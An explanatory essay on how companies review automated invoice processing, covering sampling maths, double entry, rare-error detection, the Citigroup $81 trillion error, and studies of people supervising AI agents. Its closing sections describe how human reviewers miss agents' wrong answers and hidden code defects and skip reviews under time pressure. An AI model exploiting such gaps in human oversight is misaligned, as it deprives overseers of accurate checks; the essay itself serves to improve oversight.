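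One large firm that sells to other businesses had needed 20 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each equal to one full-time employee's work) to process its invoices. After a year of development, 5 FTEs working with a bot did the same job. The bot was 60 percent accurate when it went live and took six months of changes to reach 95 percent. Two FTEs monitored it continuously, fixing faults, adding new input formats and inspecting the output. An outside firm also reviewed batches by hand.

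The paper doesn't say whether the two monitors are among the five, so the firm saved either 13 or 15 FTEs, minus the outside reviewers' time. It also doesn't say whether the 95 percent describes the bot's output before or after people corrected it, but before seems more likely. A wrong invoice cost the firm tens of thousands of dollars, so if 5 percent of invoices had stayed wrong, the firm would have lost an average of at least $500 per invoice processed.

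The project looks like a financial success. The firm paid the vendor $150,000 and consultants $100,000, and three of its own FTEs worked on the integration. If an FTE costs $80,000 a year and those three worked on it for a full year, the total is $490,000, which a saving of 13 FTEs would recover in under six months. But the firm decided not to use RPA for anything else because the set-up had been so painful. It also thought bots could handle only about half of the other tasks it wanted to automate.

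A hospital got much less from its bot, which saved roughly 0.2 FTE, or one working day a week, after about 18 months of development. The saving was small because the bot handled only two narrow billing tasks for one insurer and one department. Updates to the hospital's records system and to insurers' websites kept breaking it. The hospital paid the vendor to oversee the bot, but its own managers still reviewed the output by hand. If the 0.2 FTE does not already subtract the time spent on those reviews, the real saving may have been close to zero.

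These figures come from interviews with managers, not from time sheets. Wornow and colleagues chose the two cases from a larger set of interviews for a paper proposing a replacement for RPA, so the cases may be more discouraging than average.

### Five ways to review

Suppose a clerk at the invented company takes three minutes to enter an invoice and two minutes to compare a saved record with the original. The company could have people review the 955 completed invoices in several ways:

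| Design | What people do | Hours a day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker-checker | Approve each record before it takes effect | 32 | Invoices wait for approval |
| Review of every invoice afterwards | Compare each saved record with the original | 32 | The company may already have paid |
| Double entry | Type each invoice again without seeing the first entry | 48 | Costs as much as entering invoices by hand |
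| Random sample of 50 | Compare 50 records chosen by chance | 1.7 | Leaves about 95 percent of the errors |
| Risk-based selection of 50 | Compare the 50 records most likely to be wrong or costly | 1.7 | Misses errors in ordinary invoices |

In double entry, a program compares the two versions, and someone settles any difference by looking at the source. Clinical researchers have used it for decades to copy paper forms into databases. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, reviewed 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and pooled the error rates:

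| Method | Wrong fields | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One person types the data | 0.29% | 0.24–0.35% |
| Two people type the data independently | 0.14% | 0.08–0.20% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.21–1.60% |
| A person finds the values in medical records | 6.57% | 5.51–7.72% |

At the error rates for typing, one typist would get about 14 in a thousand five-field invoices wrong, and two typists would get about 7 wrong. The invented bot gets 6 wrong out of 955, so a company that compares it with flawless clerks is using the wrong standard. The last row is probably closest to the work of an agent that has to find an order number in a chain of emails.

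The table probably understates the benefit of double entry. Only eight of the papers had a comparison group. The others came from different projects that counted errors in different ways, and Garza and colleagues warn that this can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. Experiments that gave people the same material found a larger benefit. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, researchers planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 undergraduates to correct them. Double entry was substantially more accurate than visual checking. *Unreliable numbers* cites experiments in which visual checking led to 30 times more errors than double entry.

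This is probably because the second typist has to read the invoice. A checker who already has $2,150 on the screen may glance at the invoice and see the number they expect. According to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, double entry is still better even when one clerk types everything twice, so reading the document again seems to matter more than having a second person.

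For the invented company, retyping all 955 invoices would cancel the saving from the bot. Double entry makes more sense for only a few fields where a mistake is very expensive, such as a new supplier's bank account number.

### How large a sample has to be

If a share p of the invoices is wrong and a reviewer checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one error is

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

This assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. Setting the chance to 95 percent and solving for n gives

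```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p)
```

At an error rate of 1 percent, a reviewer needs to check 299 invoices for a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong one, the same number as for test runs of an agent. At 0.1 percent, the number is 2,995, more than three times the 955 invoices that the hypothetical bot completes in a day. The formula also assumes a very large supply of invoices. If exactly one of the day's 955 is wrong, the reviewer needs to check 908 of them for a 95 percent chance of including it.

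If six of the day's 955 invoices are wrong, a random sample of 375 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 50 takes less work but has only a 28 percent chance. If the company checks 50 invoices every day, the chance of finding at least one error reaches 96 percent after ten working days. By then the bot has made 60 errors, and the samples have included about three of them. A small random sample is therefore useful for estimating the error rate, but it leaves most errors uncorrected.

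Researchers working on *The Lothian Birth Cohort 1936*, a study of ageing, checked a sample of 100 questionnaires against the database and found 41 wrong entries in 34,500 cells, or 0.12 percent. They corrected those and decided a complete check was unnecessary. This was reasonable because most of the errors were one point off on a five-point scale. The same error rate in bank account numbers would have called for a complete check.

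A company can't assume that its error rate will match another organization's. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that the share of fields with data entry errors ranged from 0.015 percent to 2.12 percent across four sites that used the same system. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* describes a vaccine trial in the Philippines in which error rates took six to seven months to settle and varied considerably between types of form.

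Risk-based selection finds more errors for the same effort if the company can tell which records are likely to be wrong. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* compared randomly chosen questionnaires with ones that a program had flagged as suspicious. For the age field, random selection found 1 real mistake in 800 and flagging found 11 in 416, about 21 times the rate. For the number of children, the rate among flagged questionnaires was about five times as high. The filter for age at marriage produced many false alarms and no statistically significant benefit.

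Good reasons to flag an invoice include a new supplier, a changed bank account, a large amount and a completed retry. But anyone who learns the rules can avoid triggering them, and the rules will miss kinds of errors that nobody has anticipated. Reviewers should therefore also check a few randomly chosen invoices, even when they spend most of their time on the flagged ones.

### When a review pays for itself

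Reviewing an invoice is worthwhile if

```
cost of the review < error rate × detection rate × loss per error
```

The detection rate is the share of wrong invoices that the reviewer recognises. Garza and colleagues cite studies of human inspection in other fields with error rates of 16 to 30 percent, so 80 percent is a plausible assumption. With a loss of $10,000 per error and a reviewer who costs $40 an hour, the limits are:

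| Error rate | Most a review may cost | Most time it may take |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 | 10 hours |
| 1% | $80 | 2 hours |
| 0.1% | $8 | 12 minutes |
| 0.01% | $0.80 | 72 seconds |

The firm with 95 percent accuracy and losses of at least $10,000 would have saved money even if someone had spent a whole day checking each invoice, so two monitors and an outside reviewer were a modest precaution.

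The invented company has less at stake. Its six errors involve $4,900 in total, or about $817 each. If the company lost that much every time, a review would be worth up to $4.10. A two-minute check costs $1.33, so reviewing everything would save money. The actual loss is usually smaller, because suppliers often return duplicate payments and send reminders about unpaid invoices.

The automatic database query leaves only one of the six errors, the misread amount. This lowers the error rate to about 0.1 percent, so a review is now worthwhile only if it costs at most 75 cents, or just over a minute of the clerk's time. People should then review only the invoices where an error is more likely or more expensive.

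The company might then staff its process roughly as follows:

| Work | Cases a day | Minutes each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair exceptions | 45 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Explain differences, including false mismatches | 12 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Review a random sample | 50 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Review flagged invoices | 40 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Maintain the bot | – | – | 4.0 |
| Total | | | 17.2 |

The 17 hours of work require a little over two FTEs. Entering all 1,000 invoices by hand would take 50 hours, or just over six FTEs, and clerks would still have to track down the missing order numbers. Reviewing completed invoices takes less than four of the 17 hours, while exceptions take more than seven. Persuading suppliers to print the order number would therefore probably save more staff time than cutting the reviews.

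### Checks that miss the same errors

A clerk and a program can miss the same errors, just as two models can. Suppose a database query catches 90 of 100 errors and a clerk, working alone, would catch 80. If their misses are independent, 10 percent of 20 percent of the errors will get past both, which leaves 2. But if the ten that pass the query are all misread amounts, a clerk who compares the ledger with the work item catches none of them, while one who opens the original invoice might catch eight or nine. From the two separate rates alone, the company can tell only that between zero and ten errors will remain.

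To measure how many of the remaining errors the clerk catches, the company can collect such errors from suppliers' complaints and later corrections, and mix copies into the clerk's work.

When two people check the same work, the first may hurry because a second check follows, and the second may trust the first. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which searching in pairs did not improve people's detection of rare targets.

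### Why reviewers miss rare errors

A clerk who reviews invoices after good automatic checks may see only one with an error in every thousand. Psychologists have studied similar conditions by asking people to search images for a target that seldom appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises a classic experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

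*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. It found no reliable change in how well people could tell targets from other objects, but people became much more inclined to answer that no target was there. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no sign of being less affected than novices, so training alone may not help much.

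The effect may be smaller than the average suggests, because small studies reported the most extreme results and Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. Comparing numbers on an invoice also differs from looking for a knife in an X-ray image, but an invoice reviewer has the same reason to expect the next case to be fine.

Reviews are therefore less useful when errors are rare, for two reasons. If the error rate falls from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, there are fewer errors to find, and the clerk probably finds a smaller share of them. A company that measured an 80 percent detection rate in the bot's first month shouldn't assume the same rate a year later.

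One remedy is to plant errors. Airports already do this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener immediately afterwards that the image was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with 102 students looking for a letter T among Ls. Only 10 percent of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that contained one, with feedback after each answer, helped the students find more Ts in the ordinary displays.

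Planting mostly helped people find targets that resembled the planted ones. Planting only typing errors in invoices would therefore do little to help clerks notice a wrong supplier. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image, so planting is not guaranteed to replace a second reviewer.

Planting errors also lets the company measure its detection rate. If a clerk catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 70 percent, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. The planted invoices should be copies that appear only in the review list, because any that enter the ledger may cause a wrong payment.

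### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

Maker-checker can fail even when the error is enormous. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times reported, based on an internal account of the event, that both the employee who entered the transaction and the official who checked it missed the error (*Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280*, The Irish Times, 2025).

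The trouble began in mid-March, when a check for possible sanctions violations blocked four payments to an escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they stayed stuck in the system. The technology team told the employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. Its amount field already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but didn't.

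A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit was posted, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. No money left the bank. Citigroup said that a payment of this size could not have gone out and that other controls would have stopped it (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*).

The checker probably confirmed that the entry existed without reading the amount, since anyone who read it would have been unlikely to approve it. A range check in the form would have caught the error before approval. The unfamiliar screen also matters, because people tend to work around the normal system when something has already gone wrong, and their usual habits help little there.

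One case can't show how often maker-checker works, since nobody reports the mistakes a checker catches. Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from 13 the year before, according to The Irish Times. In each, the bank processed a wrong amount but could recover the money. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive public figures for other banks.

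### Skills and costs missing from the business case

Reviewers also need to know what a correct invoice looks like, which they learned by doing the work the bot now does. Interviews summarised by the American Accounting Association found that employees rely on the bot and may forget how to do the task by hand. A new clerk who has never entered invoices by hand may not know that one supplier always bills in euros, and would then approve an invoice in the wrong currency.

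The loss of this knowledge becomes an urgent problem when the bot stops for a week. A company can preserve some of it by having each reviewer enter a few ordinary invoices by hand every week. Reviewers also get practice from the 45 daily exceptions, but those are mostly unusual cases.

According to the interviews, firms also often underestimate the true cost of RPA, including maintenance and security. The invented company could easily do this by counting the 50 hours of typing it saves and leaving out the 17 hours in the staffing table. The study gives no figure for the underestimate, so a firm can't use it to work out how much to add to its budget.

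Some firms couldn't begin such a calculation. In *Q&A* (Hurst, 2023), Nathan Waddoups, one of the researchers behind the interviews, described a company that got into trouble with its external auditors because it did not know how many bots it had.

### People supervising agents

An agent's errors can be more scattered than a bot's. This creates more work for reviewers, because finding one wrong invoice gives them less help in finding the others.

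*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people check a computer-use agent's work. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged answers that an agent running GPT-5 had found on the web. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants could see the agent's written steps and screenshots, and could search the web themselves. Each person used the agent's normal display for some tasks and a new one for others. The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

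| | Normal display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Someone who guessed would be right half the time. The study's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the normal display and none with the new one. The new display therefore made people more confident about wrong answers without helping them identify more of those answers as wrong.

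In an earlier round with other designs, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They caught 39 percent of the wrong answers when a flowchart showed the agent's steps, and 65 percent when a list showed the requirements the answer had to meet. The tasks differed between the designs, so this is only weak evidence that the list works better. For invoices, it suggests showing the reviewer the original document and the saved fields, without the agent's account of how it worked.

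People who supervise coding agents make similar mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants six programming tasks each. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but contained a hidden defect. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

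Participants spent 10.8 minutes on a task when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects. Advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is another reason for reviewers to keep practising the work they check.

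Alertness seemed to fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty. If the pattern holds, seeing one error will do little to help an accounts clerk catch the next one hundreds of correct invoices later.

Dissanayake and colleagues also showed participants their results halfway through. The share of hidden defects they resolved then rose from 28 to 51 percent, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Telling clerks which errors they missed seems easy to try.

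### When checking takes longer than doing

Reviewing an agent's work can take more time than the agent saves. If entering an invoice takes three minutes and reviewing the agent's entry takes four, about as long as the web answers took, a full review of 955 invoices takes 64 hours, compared with 48 hours to enter them by hand. The company saves time only if people review less than three quarters of the invoices, not counting the time they spend on corrections.

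An invoice should be quicker to check than a question about museum prices, so two minutes is probably more realistic. But the four-minute figure would apply if the reviewer had to read the agent's steps as well as the record it saved.

Watching the agent live takes even longer. The agent that fetched breast-imaging reports took 207 seconds a case, and at that speed one person would need 57 hours to watch an agent process 1,000 invoices. Live supervision does let people intervene before the agent saves anything. Users in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) stepped in when an agent chose the wrong element, repeated the same useless action or did not follow a preference they had not mentioned. Most of these cases do not need constant attention, because a program can stop an agent that repeats itself and a company can write down its preferences beforehand.

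Staff who are short of time will cut back on reviews themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 42.1 percent of survey respondents said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent approval requests can make reviews worse as well as slower. A clerk asked to approve 955 invoices a day may therefore approve them all with very little checking.

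Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers set limits for their agents beforehand, planned the work with them and monitored them during the run, as well as reviewing the finished work. A staffing estimate that counts only the final review is therefore too low.

An update to an agent's model can make the agent's measured error rate out of date. A company can combine months of samples from an unchanged bot into a precise estimate, but with an agent it has to start again after each change of model. If a reviewer checks 299 invoices under the new version and finds no errors, the company can be 95 percent confident that the rate of errors the reviewer would recognise is below about 1 percent. At two minutes per invoice, this takes ten hours. The company can manage that a few times a year, but not if the vendor changes the model every week without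 notice.

Some proposed remedies resemble older office practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. For an amount, this is double entry, in which the clerk types what the invoice shows and a program compares it with the agent's figure. The paper also recommends showing a completed batch of related changes together. A clerk who sees all of one supplier's invoices for the month can spot one that is ten times larger than the rest much more easily than a clerk who sees them one at a time.

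Nobody has established how many agents one person can supervise. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the right threshold for human review is unknown, especially when one operator oversees many agents. It recommends measuring how many errors people detect, how long they take and whether they recover from the failure. A company can do this by planting errors in the agents' work, giving a reviewer more agents each week, and stopping when the reviewer starts to catch a smaller share of the errors.
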